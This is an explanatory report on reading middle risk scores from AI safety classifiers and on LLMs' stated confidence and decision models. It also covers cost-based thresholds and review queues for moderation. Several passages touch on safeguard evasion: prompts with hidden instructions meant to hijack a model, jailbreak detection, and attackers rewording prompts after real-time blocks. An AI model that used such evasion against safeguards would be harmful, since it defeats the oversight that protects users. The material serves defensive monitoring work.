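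Ding and colleagues' guard, FlexGuard, returns a risk score from 0 to 100, with 20 points for each grade. They call the score calibrated, by which they mean that it follows severity. A score of 55 is in the moderate band, from 40 to 60, and does not mean a 55% chance of harm.

*ReasoningShield* (2025) provides the most direct measurement of how well a classifier identifies a middle risk level. It presents a guard model that checks the reasoning some language models write before they answer. The guard's F1 score was 0.930 for safe, 0.824 for potentially harmful and 0.919 for harmful. Among the potentially harmful cases, it labelled as safe some misinformation that takes outside knowledge to recognise, and it labelled as harmful some cybersecurity texts framed as education or simulation. The test included only cases where at least two of three annotators agreed on the label, so performance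 on real borderline cases is likely to be lower.

No published work seems to report an AUROC for how well these guards separate neighbouring grades, or to check whether a score of 0.55 for the middle grade is right 55% of the time. A company that treats "controversial" and "unsafe" content differently would have to measure both discrimination and calibration on its own labelled cases.

### What a raw 0.55 from an overconfident guard is likely to mean

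Dividing the logit of 0.55 by Hu's fitted temperatures gives a rough corrected score of 0.52 at a temperature of 2.7 and 0.51 at 9.0. Pinneri and Louizos fitted a temperature of 5.0, the highest they allowed, for Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which also gives 0.51. On balanced data, a raw 0.55 from such a system therefore means roughly even odds. Even a raw 0.95 becomes only 0.58 to 0.75 at Hu's temperatures.

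This is an inference, because one temperature has to fit all scores and depends mostly on the confident ones. The error rates in the least confident half of verdicts are more direct evidence. They averaged 37%, and verdicts at 0.55 were probably wrong more often because they are at the bottom of that half. Llama-3.1-8B was wrong on 60% of its least confident half, an error rate worse than chance that no temperature could correct.

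The meaning of a 0.55 score also depends on whether a system flags too much or too little. OLMo rarely flags anything, so on balanced data its "unsafe" verdicts at 0.55 may well be right more than 55% of the time, and its "safe" verdicts at 0.55 less than 55% of the time. Llama flags nearly everything, so its "unsafe" verdicts at 0.55 deserve less trust. Both statements are inferences from overall error rates.

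Where 2% of conversations are harmful, the base-rate correction turns a balanced-data score of 0.51 or 0.52 into a probability of about 2%, so the guard's score would add almost nothing to the base rate. This assumes that ordinary harmless conversations score near 0.55 as often as the harmless items in benchmarks, many of which were included because they look dangerous. If ordinary ones did so only a tenth as often, the probability of harm would be about 18%. None of these studies measured how often harmless conversations in real traffic score near 0.55, so a company would have to label its own conversations near that score to find out which figure is closer.

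## Confidence figures reported by general-purpose language models

Many companies have no guard model and instead ask a general-purpose language model to label each conversation low, medium or high risk and to give its confidence from 0 to 100. If the reply is "high risk, 55", the 55 is verbalized confidence, a number the model generated as part of its text.

### How a model writes a number

A language model produces a confidence figure the same way it produces any other word. It assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software picks one. Suppose the probabilities are 40% for "95", 35% for "90", 15% for "85" and 10% for "55". If the software always picks the most probable word, every reply will contain 95. If it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, about one reply in ten will contain 55.

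A score of 55 may therefore be due to chance. Repeating the request several times would help to check this. If the other replies give scores like 90 and 95, the 55 was due to chance. If the scores mostly fall between 50 and 60, something in this conversation makes the model write lower numbers than usual.

The model doesn't base its confidence figure on a record of how often its earlier verdicts were right, so the figure need not match any actual frequency. It can still be informative, because the probability that the model outputs a given number depends on the text it has just read.

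### Why the figures cluster near the top

Most confidence figures that language models write in their answers are high. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five Qwen2.5 models factual and mathematical questions and had them state their confidence from 0 to 100. Of 15,000 figures, 13,121 (87%) were 90 or higher. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions and answered 57% of them correctly.

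Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, show the same pattern. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses from three such models to each of a large set of mathematics questions. Fewer than 5% of the confidence figures were below 0.5, and even the wrong answers mostly had high figures.

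One suggested cause of this overconfidence is that models imitate how people write about their own certainty. Later training on instructions and human ratings seems to make it worse. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) cites studies in which this training pushed the confidence figures that models wrote further towards certainty.

Rewarding honest figures does less to correct this than one might expect. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many replies, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more probable. A figure that the model almost never writes almost never earns a reward. Wang and colleagues prove that the push towards a given figure is

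π × (u − J)

where π is the probability that the model writes the figure, u is the figure's expected reward and J is the average reward over all the figures it might write.

Suppose a model answers 55% of some type of question correctly, and its reward in training is minus the Brier penalty. Its expected penalty is 0.2475 if it reports a confidence of 0.55 and 0.4075 if it reports 0.95. The push towards 0.55 is the share of replies that report 0.55, multiplied by the difference between the average penalty and the penalty for 0.55. If the model reports 0.95 in 98% of replies and 0.55 in the other 2%, the average penalty is 0.4043 and the push is 0.02 × (0.4043 − 0.2475) = 0.003. If it reported each figure half the time, the push would be 0.04, about 13 times as strong.

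When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of this kind, calibration error fell but AUROC for correct answers did not rise. The model had learned to switch between a few confidence figures that it used often. Its success rate was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

To fix this, they train the model to report a wider range of confidence figures before reinforcement learning starts. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own score, which is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If the model solves a question 55% of the time, its correct answers get a target of 0.775 and its wrong ones 0.275, so the average target across all its answers is 0.55. They then train the model on equal numbers of examples for each target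 value. Across 16 benchmarks, this improved both calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried.

The choice of training examples strongly affects how well a model's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes training Gemma on how often its own repeated answers were right. The first version left out questions that the model usually got wrong, so nearly every target was high, and AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. With those questions included, AUROC rose to 0.774, but the model then wrote almost nothing except 5% and 95%, so a model trained this way would almost never write 55%. It was right on 22% of the answers it rated 5% and 77% of those it rated 95%.

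### Whether a rare 0.55 is informative

If a model nearly always reports a confidence of 90 or more, a 55 is unusual. It is informative only if the model's verdicts at 55 are right more or less often than its other verdicts.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 verdicts, the model gives 950 a confidence of 0.95, and 80% of these are right. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 0.55, and half of these are right. The 0.55 is useful because verdicts with that score are wrong two and a half times as often as the others. But only 25 of the 215 mistakes have it, so the company cannot take a 0.95 as a sign that a verdict is right. The AUROC for correct verdicts is 0.54, close to chance, because in 86% of the pairs of a right and a wrong verdict, both score 0.95. A 0.55 can therefore deserve attention even when the AUROC is this low.

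A low figure may also come from the prompt. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on four-option questions, with a prompt explaining that 100 means certain and 25 is the level of random guessing. Nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's figures were either near 25 or between 80 and 100. On questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, models tended to write 25 even when they guessed right far more often than one time in four. They apparently used the prompt's 25 to mean "I don't know". A risk prompt that describes 50 as a coin toss may well produce figures near 50 for the same reason.

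Asking for confidence on a different scale is a good way to test for this. If a figure of 55 reflects real doubt about a conversation, the same conversation should also come out low on a scale of words. Ghosh and colleagues tried three formats:

- a whole number from 0 to 100
- one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea"
- a choice between answering and passing, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass

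The standard set before data collection was a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between formats. The actual correlations were 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and choices, and −0.07 between numbers and choices. They were low partly because nearly all the numbers were above 90, which left little variation to correlate with the other formats.

The models' choices between answering and passing are harder to explain. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 points on average, which is better than passing only if p is above two thirds. A model that is at least 90% sure should therefore always answer. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they reported a confidence of 90 or higher.

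In ConfidenceBench, however, Claude Opus 4.6 gave confidence figures across the whole range, and its accuracy rose steadily with them, so a middling figure from that model did mean a middling chance of being right on those questions. On a hard enough test, middling figures are no longer rare, but they are still inaccurate. The AI data company Scale found that on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, OpenAI's older model o3 gave an average confidence of 55% and was right 20% of the time. Its predecessor, o1, averaged 93% and was right 8% of the time.

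### Written figures compared with other signals

The token probabilities behind an answer usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than a confidence figure the model writes. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence both ways for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek and Qwen 80B on 1,000 four-option factual questions. The first measure was the probability of the model's chosen answer, after temperature scaling on another 1,000 questions. For the second, a separate request showed the model its own answer and asked it to pick one of ten confidence levels, from "no chance" to "almost certain", each covering a tenth of the scale.

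AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers was between 0.53 and 0.60 for the written confidence levels and between 0.63 and 0.75 for token probabilities. Isotonic regression nearly removed the calibration error of the written levels, but it did not make them useful for finding mistakes, because recalibration cannot add discrimination.

However, the written levels contained some information that the token probabilities did not. When Kumaran and colleagues later allowed the models to decline questions, the written levels helped predict which ones they declined, even after accounting for token probabilities.

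Ghosh and colleagues compared written confidence with two other signals, and had registered their hypotheses in advance. One signal was agreement among ten sampled answers. The other was a probe that reads the model's internal state before it answers. On all the test questions together, expected calibration error was 0.036 for written confidence, 0.037 for the probe and 0.043 for agreement, differences small enough to be chance. A fairer comparison uses only the 842 questions for which all three signals were available:

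| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written label | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Written confidence has the lowest calibration error but the worst Brier score. The models were right on 28% of these questions, and after calibration the written labels mostly stayed close to that base rate. Always predicting 28% would give a Brier score of 0.202. Written labels improve on that by 0.031, while agreement improves on it by 0.056. The models wrote their confidence on the five-label scale, so this result is weak evidence about figures from 0 to 100, which may be worse.

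Older results seem to favor written confidence. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) cites a 2023 study of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the first two versions of Claude, in which written confidence was often better calibrated than probabilities estimated from repeated answers. This result concerns only calibration, and a better-calibrated signal can still be worse at identifying mistakes, as written ratings were in Hu's safety tests.

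#### Accuracy and stated confidence inside the model

Miao and Ungar studied three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to find out why a model's written confidence figure doesn't reflect its internal state, even when that state contains a good signal of whether the model is right. At each step, the internal state is a list of several thousand numbers. A probe finds the weighted sum of these numbers that best predicts a given quantity.

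In Qwen2.5-7B, one such sum had a correlation of 0.80 with how often the model answered a question correctly. Another predicted the confidence figure the model would write. The two sets of weights were nearly perpendicular, as their cosine similarity stayed below 0.04 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones).

This does not quite prove that the two signals are unrelated. The numbers in the internal state are correlated with one another, so two sums with perpendicular weights can still rise and fall together. In a more persuasive experiment, Miao and Ungar added a "high confidence" pattern to the internal state of Llama-3.1-8B while it rated its confidence on mathematics questions. This raised the average rating from 45 to 86, and subtracting the pattern lowered it to 18. The questions were the same each time, so the rating can move across most of the scale without any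 change in what the model is judging.

They also found that asking for an answer and a confidence rating in one reply made matters worse. When the model only rated its confidence, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When it also solved the problem in the same reply, the directions were opposed, with a similarity as low as −0.63. A company can avoid this by asking for the confidence in a separate request, but Kumaran and colleagues did that and their AUROC still never exceeded 0.60.

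In Miao and Ungar's tests, adjusting the written figure to match the internal signal reduced calibration error by a factor of 4 to 7. This method requires access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model do not have. If the provider also withholds token probabilities, as some do, the main alternative to the written figure is to ask the model for its verdict several times.

### ConfidenceBench

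Most of these experiments used small or older models. ConfidenceBench covers 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all from spring 2026 or earlier. Its 200 unpublished questions fall into four equal groups: spatial puzzles, exact calculations, recall of a particular word from a well-known book, and facts unavailable to the model. Each model answered every question three times.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A person with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% would give 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last with 0.367, although it was newer than several models that beat it. More reasoning helped up to a point. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at its low setting, 0.117 at the standard one and 0.121 at the high one.

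The ranking reflects accuracy as well as the quality of the confidence figures, because a model that is right more often can more easily get a low Brier score. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 82.7% of questions, so writing 83% every time would have given it a Brier score of 0.143. Its actual figures lowered that score by 0.040. The person was right on 70.5% of questions, so a constant figure would have scored 0.208, and the person's actual figures lowered that by 0.103. By this measure the person's confidence was far more informative than the model's, even though their Brier scores were almost equal. However, results from one volunteer are weak evidence about people in general.

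Written confidence figures from the best models were still informative on these questions, but those from the worst were misleading, so a company has to test the particular model it uses.

### From question answering to risk labels

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with a known answer. The figures should also cluster when models assign risk labels, because the clustering comes from how models write numbers and hardly depends on the subject. It is much less certain that the effects would be the same size.

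Agreement among repeated answers may lose much of its advantage as a measure of confidence when the answer is a yes-or-no risk label. When a model doesn't know a birth year, its guesses can scatter over dozens of years, which reveals its uncertainty. With only two possible labels, all wrong answers are the same, so a model that mislabels a conversation in 90% of its replies shows 90% agreement. Such consistent mistakes are likely when the model's definition of "high risk" differs from the company's.

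*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports a near-perfect AUROC of 0.999 for repeated answers, but the signal it used was the number of correct answers out of ten. Computing that number requires the answer key, so the result doesn't show how well repeated answers would work when the correct answers are unknown.

Confidence figures are also ambiguous for risk labels in a way they are not for trivia answers. A model that labels a conversation "high risk" may write 55 as its estimate of how dangerous the conversation is, when the company wanted the probability that the label is correct. Asking for the probability that a reviewer following the company's written policy would choose the same label helps. The closest direct evidence on safety labels is still Hu's results on six small models, which come from a ten-point scale.

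### Decision models that return a probability

In autumn 2026, several companies released models that skip the text altogether. TypeSafe, a start-up, launched Jev in September. OpenAI's Decisions API, built with its GPT-6 Luna model, became generally available on 22 October, and Levin (2026), in *Jev-Style Decision Models in MySQL with vsql-ai*, lists Google's Gemini Decision 1 as another example. Willison (2026), in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, notes that OpenAI's service supports the same three types of question as Jev:

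- a yes-or-no question, for which the model returns the probability of "yes"
- a choice from a fixed list of options
- a score on ordered levels that the developer describes, such as low, medium and high risk

These models solve one problem with written figures, because they can return any value between 0 and 1 and need not pick a number that looks natural in a sentence. Reading the output still takes care. For a choice, Jev returns a probability for each option and also a separate "confidence", which *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* gives as

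confidence = (K × p − 1) / (K − 1)

where K is the number of options and p is the highest probability. The formula stretches the scale so that 0 means all options are equally likely and 1 means certainty.

| Options | Confidence when the top probability is 0.55 | Top probability when the confidence is 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

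When Jev has three levels to choose from, an output of "High risk, confidence 0.55" corresponds to a probability of 0.70. Someone who copies the wrong field into a dashboard will misstate the figure for every case.

#### What the makers claim

TypeSafe's founder promises calibrated probabilities with every answer (Almeida, 2026, *Introducing System One Models and Jev*) and credits the training method, reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions. But the announcement explains "calibrated" as "higher confidence means higher accuracy", which describes discrimination rather than calibration. A model that was right 40% of the time at a confidence of 0.55 and 66% of the time at 0.95 would meet this description and still be badly overconfident.

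*Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) quotes TypeSafe as using the predictions of the largest outside models as reference probabilities. Agreement with those models is evidence of calibration only to the extent that they are calibrated themselves.

OpenAI is more cautious. In its announcement, it describes the yes-or-no output as an estimate of the probability that a condition is true (*OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna*, 2026). In its guide, quoted by Levin, it tells developers to set thresholds with labelled examples from their own application.

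#### What outside tests found

*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, by Deußer and colleagues at the University of Bonn, is the largest test of Jev, covering 346,009 requests over 37 datasets. Jev's probabilities for choices were well calibrated overall. Jev also ranked cases very well on safety data. Its AUROC was 0.949 on ToxiGen, a set of statements about minority groups. On ToxicChat, it was 0.989 for toxicity and 0.994 for attempts to bypass safeguards. Its average AUROC over the eight categories in OpenAI's moderation dataset was 0.972.

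The yes-or-no probabilities were less well calibrated. In a set of 116 prompts, some of which contained hidden instructions meant to hijack a model, Jev gave only half of the attacks a score of 0.5 or more, but every prompt that scored that high was an attack. In this small set, a prompt with a score of 0.55 would therefore almost certainly have been an attack, although the score implies a probability of only 55%.

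Other tests found the opposite error, with scores that were too high. *Beyond Ranking* (Lin, 2026) used Jev to grade the relevance of search results on ordered levels, like those of a risk scale. Of the results that Jev scored above 0.9, human assessors considered only 66% relevant. A two-parameter correction, fitted to 2,257 labelled pairs from an earlier year, removed much of the error on the later data. After the correction, Jev had a better Brier score than the four other systems compared, mainly because it discriminated better.

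Islam's test, run by a consultancy, is one of the few to report accuracy for confidence scores in the middle of the scale. Jev assigned each bank customer's message to one of 77 topics. Answers with a confidence of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, and those between 0.6 and 0.7 were right 44% of the time. Overall accuracy was 79.5%, close to the Bonn group's 79.7% on the full test set. For 6.2% of messages, Jev gave the correct topic a probability of exactly 0, which rescaling the scores cannot correct.

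Islam also summarises Rafe and Das's audit of Jev's answers about Texas police crash reports. Jev's probabilities in that audit were too close to 0.5, as they were for the hijacking prompts. The tests gave different results because calibration depends on the data, as Molas argued when Jev came out.

Wording also affects these models' answers. Roitman describes a study of six Jev set-ups on four hate-speech datasets, in which adding explicit definitions of hate speech changed up to 28% of the predictions without consistently improving them. The *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) cites work showing that Jev is sensitive to the names of the options and gives inconsistent answers to logically linked questions. A company could test the effect of option names by renaming "high risk" to "level 3" and checking whether a score of 0.55 stays near 0.55.

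There is much less public evidence on OpenAI's service. The announcement quotes a customer, Box, that tried it on 30 insurance certificates. Even 30 right answers out of 30 would be compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026, written with Hamel Husain) compared six decision models on 100 records of an AI agent that handles apartment rentals. OpenAI's model was best at separating failed records from successful ones, but a set of 100 contains few records near any one score. If ten records scored between 0.5 and 0.6 and five of those were failures, the true failure rate in that range could be anywhere from about 24% to 76%.

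## From a score to a safety decision

How a company should respond to a conversation depends on both the probability of harm and how bad each possible mistake would be. A probability of 0.55 can justify having someone read the conversation without justifying closing the user's account.

### The cost rule for two classes

Suppose a company can either act on a conversation or leave it alone. Acting on a harmless conversation is a false alarm and costs C_FP. Leaving a harmful one alone is a miss and costs C_FN. If the probability of harm is p, three steps give the cheaper choice:

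1. Leaving the conversation alone is a mistake with probability p, so it costs p × C_FN on average.
2. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so it costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average.
3. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than p × C_FN, which means

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 1/21, or about 0.048. Let the less harmful error count as 1 unit of harm. At a score of 0.55, leaving the conversation alone then does 11 units of harm on average and acting does 0.45, so the company should act. If a false alarm does four times as much harm as a miss, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. Acting at 0.55 then does 1.8 units of harm on average and not acting does 0.55, so the company should not act. The first ratio might suit a decision to read a conversation that may be about building a weapon, and the second might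 suit a decision to close a customer's account over an insult.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, and a rough estimate of that ratio is often enough. At a calibrated 0.55, acting has the lower expected cost whenever a miss costs more than 0.82 times as much as a false alarm (0.45 / 0.55). If a company can't decide whether a miss is 10 or 40 times as bad as a false alarm, the corresponding thresholds are 0.091 and 0.024, and 0.55 is far above both. Ferrer advises setting the costs together with experts in the application. If acting on a harmful conversation also has a cost, such as a reviewer's time, the company should subtract it from C_FN.

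A threshold of 0.5 is correct only when false positives and false negatives are equally bad. It then minimises the number of mistakes, which is rarely what a safety team wants. Saha noticed people using the decision models' default of 0.50 without checking whether it suited their task.

Some developers deliberately accept more false alarms. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" around dangerous requests, where its classifiers also block some harmless ones. It made this margin larger for its Claude Fable 5 model than for earlier models, to be more confident that the classifiers would catch harmful requests.

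### Calibrated scores or a tuned threshold

The cost rule compares a probability with a threshold, so it gives wrong answers if the score is not a probability. For example, a score of 0.55 from a classifier calibrated on balanced data means only a 1.2% chance of harm where 1% of conversations are harmful. If the threshold is 0.048, a company using the raw score would act when it should not, because the true probability is below the threshold. The equivalent threshold for the raw score is 0.83.

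A company with labelled cases can avoid the problem by choosing the threshold directly. For each candidate threshold, it counts the false alarms and misses among those cases, multiplies each count by a weight for how serious that error is, and adds the results. It then uses the threshold with the lowest total. This requires only that harmful cases tend to score above harmless ones. In Saha's example, a model gives every failure a score of 0.40 and every success 0.10. All the failures are missed at the default threshold of 0.50, but lowering it to 0.30 classifies every case correctly.

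Saha recommends choosing the threshold on four fifths of the labelled cases, testing it on the remaining fifth, and repeating this until each fifth has served once as the test. For an automatic alert, Saha suggests a minimum of 80% for both precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of failures that the model catches). Three of the six decision models could meet both minimums. Among the thresholds that met them, Saha chose the one with the highest F1, a score that gives precision and recall equal weight. A company for which a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm should instead choose the threshold with the lowest total cost.

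*Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2018) shows that which of two models is better can depend on how the user sets the threshold. Model A ranks cases better, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.67 for model B, but model B has the better Brier score, 0.24 against 0.33. The table gives each model's average loss when every value of C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN) between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

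| Threshold | Loss for model A | Loss for model B |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Equal to C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN) | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| Leaves that same share of cases unflagged | 0.188 | 0.248 |

Model B has the lower loss when the user treats the scores as probabilities. Model A has the lowest loss in the table, but only when the user relies on the order of its scores. The ranking method in the last row suits data with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations, because it sets the number of flags only from how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss were 20 times as bad, it would flag 95% of conversations, even if only one in 1,000 were harmful. Searching labelled cases for the threshold with the lowest loss avoids this problem.

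Calibrated scores still have a practical advantage. If costs change, or a company adds an action with different costs, it can calculate the new threshold in seconds. A tuned threshold works for one action at one set of costs, so the company has to search the labelled cases again when it adds an action or the costs change. Both approaches need fresh labels when the traffic changes.

### Three levels and three actions

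A company can make a table of the cost of each action at each of the three true risk levels, which Ferrer calls a cost matrix. The costs below are invented and in arbitrary units.

| Action | Truly low | Truly medium | Truly high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 0 | 1 | 40 |
| Have a person read it | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Pause the account at once | 10 | 8 | 0 |

Reviewing high-risk conversations is more urgent than reviewing harmless ones because harm may occur while they wait in the queue. Medium risk here means a minor breach of the rules, which is not worth a reviewer's time by itself.

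An action's average cost is the sum, over the three levels, of each level's probability times the action's cost at that level. The next table shows the average costs for three conversations with calibrated scores, with the lowest in each row in bold.

| Verdict | Scores for low, medium and high | Leave | Read | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, 0.55 | 0.55, 0.44, 0.01 | **0.84** | 2.03 | 9.02 |
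| Low, 0.55 | 0.55, 0.01, 0.44 | 17.61 | **3.32** | 5.58 |
| High, 0.55 | 0.15, 0.30, 0.55 | 22.30 | **3.65** | 3.90 |

Two conversations with the verdict "low, 0.55" should be handled differently, and one of them should be handled the same way as the conversation labelled "high, 0.55". At these costs, any conversation with 0.55 on "low" is worth reading if its score for "high" is above 0.043. A system that sends only "high" verdicts to reviewers would miss nearly all such conversations.

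Simpler rules can lose this information too. Prodia's *Classifying Images*, the documentation for an image classifier with four severity levels, passes on a recommendation to pick the lowest level worth flagging and add up the scores for that level and those above it. If the company starts at "medium", both "low, 0.55" conversations total 0.45, so no threshold on that total can separate them. If it starts at "high", the totals are 0.01 and 0.44, which a threshold can separate. Adding up scores works well when every level in the total calls for the same action at about the same cost.

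### Precision when harm is rare

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose 0.1% of one million conversations are harmful, and the classifier flags 78% of the harmful conversations and 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 780 harmful conversations and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 93% of its flags would be false alarms.

| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
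| Harmful | 1,000 | 780 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,770 |

Precision is 780 / 10,770, or 7%, so about 13 of every 14 flags are false alarms. Reading all 10,770 flags at five minutes each would take about 900 hours.

The base rate of 0.1% is an assumption, but the other two rates come from a working system. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess its own conversations. After each response, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. On Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

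These rates measure agreement with the stronger classifier, which can be wrong. Some of the 9,990 "false alarms" might be harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed, and some of the 780 "true" flags might be harmless. Measuring the actual precision would require people to judge a sample of flags from real traffic.

A flag with these rates has a likelihood ratio of 78 at any base rate. Its precision would be 44% if 1% of conversations were harmful, and 55% if about 1.5% were.

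When harm is this rare, reducing false alarms raises precision more than catching more harm does. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in a test of four model sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, both at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At a base rate of 0.1%, switching from the smallest to the largest would raise precision only from 1.6% to 8.8%. To reach 50% precision while still catching 78% of harm, a classifier would need a false-alarm rate of 0.078%.

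#### Whether 7% is good enough

A precision of 7% can be acceptable. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a conversation is worth reading when its probability of being harmful is above 4.8%, so reading all 10,770 flagged conversations is worthwhile on average. But 7% is an average, and conversations that scored just above the flagging cutoff are probably harmful less often. The company should compare the rate of harm among those conversations with 4.8%, and may find that it is better to leave some of them unread.

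Ferrer recommends dividing a system's total cost by that of the lowest-cost policy that makes the same decision for every input. A ratio above 1 means the company would do better without the classifier. Here that policy is to flag nothing, which misses all 1,000 harmful conversations and costs 20,000 if a miss costs 20 and a false alarm costs 1. The classifier's 220 misses and 9,990 false alarms cost 14,390, so the ratio is 0.72. If a miss cost only 10, the ratio would be 1.22. The classifier does better than flagging nothing only if a miss costs more than about 12.8 times as much as a false alarm.

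#### Improving precision with a second check

One way to raise precision is to run a slower, more accurate classifier on the flagged conversations. Anthropic uses such a cascade to protect Claude against attempts to get round its safeguards. The first classifier uses little compute and screens every exchange, and only the exchanges it flags go to a second classifier that uses more. More false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flag there leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

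If the second classifier catches 90% of the 780 harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the 9,990 harmless ones, about 702 true flags and 100 false ones remain, and precision rises to 88%. The 1% rate is optimistic, because a classifier is more likely to flag a harmless conversation that another classifier has wrongly flagged. If the second classifier wrongly flags 10% of them, precision is 41%.

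Another way is to combine flags from the same account. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's system groups self-assessment flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to the safety team. If 1% of harmless conversations are falsely flagged, a harmless account with 20 conversations a day has an 18% chance of at least one false flag that day, but only a 0.1% chance of three or more. This calculation assumes the flags are independent. They won't be for a crime novelist whose conversations all look suspicious, so a person should still read some of them before closing the account.

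Acting on a flag can also make later flags less reliable. According to 凤凰网, using self-assessment to block attacks in real time reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers learn from each block which wording to change. Reviewing flags later doesn't give attackers that feedback, but it doesn't stop the first harmful answer either.

### Precision in live use

Precision depends on the base rate, so precision measured on a balanced test set is a poor guide to what share of the flags a reviewer sees will be correct. OpenAI's (2026) model card for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse images reports offline and live evaluations separately and includes a section on interpreting precision in live use.

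*OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, on images uploaded by users, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Precision, the share of flagged images that are abusive, would therefore rise by a factor of about 1 / 0.52 = 1.9. This fits OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. Because the figure is relative, it could describe a rise from 4% to 8% or from 40% to 80%.

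Two companies that tried the classifier early reported absolute figures. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. These figures may differ because the companies have different users, used different thresholds or counted different outcomes, since a case can deserve a flag without leading to a ban. Another company could not use either figure to predict its own results.

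A single threshold can also protect some people less than others. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out that, according to the model card, the classifier flagged about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. Its miss rate for Black children was therefore 2.5 to 4 times as high as for the other groups. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI with publishing the gap and expect that other companies' classifiers, which have no public model cards, may have similar gaps.

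Detection rates alone do not show why a classifier misses more abuse in one group than in another. If the scores for the affected group are too low but still in the right order, recalibrating them or using a lower threshold for that group would close the gap. If the classifier is worse at separating abusive from harmless images in that group, a lower threshold would catch more abuse but also raise many more false alarms. Better training data would be the lasting remedy in that case. An ROC curve for each group would help distinguish these two causes.

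### Leaving unsure cases to people

A company can let the classifier abstain, so that it decides a case only when its confidence is high and otherwise passes the case to a person or a stronger system.

The cost rule extends to this choice. Suppose a miss costs 20, a false alarm costs 4 and having a person decide costs 1. Leaving a conversation alone costs 20p on average and acting automatically costs 4(1 − p). The cheapest option is then

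- to leave the conversation alone if p is below 0.05
- to pass it to a person if p is between 0.05 and 0.75
- to act automatically if p is above 0.75.

A conversation that scores 0.55 goes to a human reviewer. If no reviewers were available, the threshold for action would be 4/24, or 0.17, and the company should act on the conversation automatically. The decision also depends on how accurate the reviewers are. If they miss a tenth of harmful conversations, the average loss from review at 0.55 is 1 + 0.1 × 0.55 × 20 = 2.1, compared with 1.8 from acting at once.

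#### The risk-coverage curve

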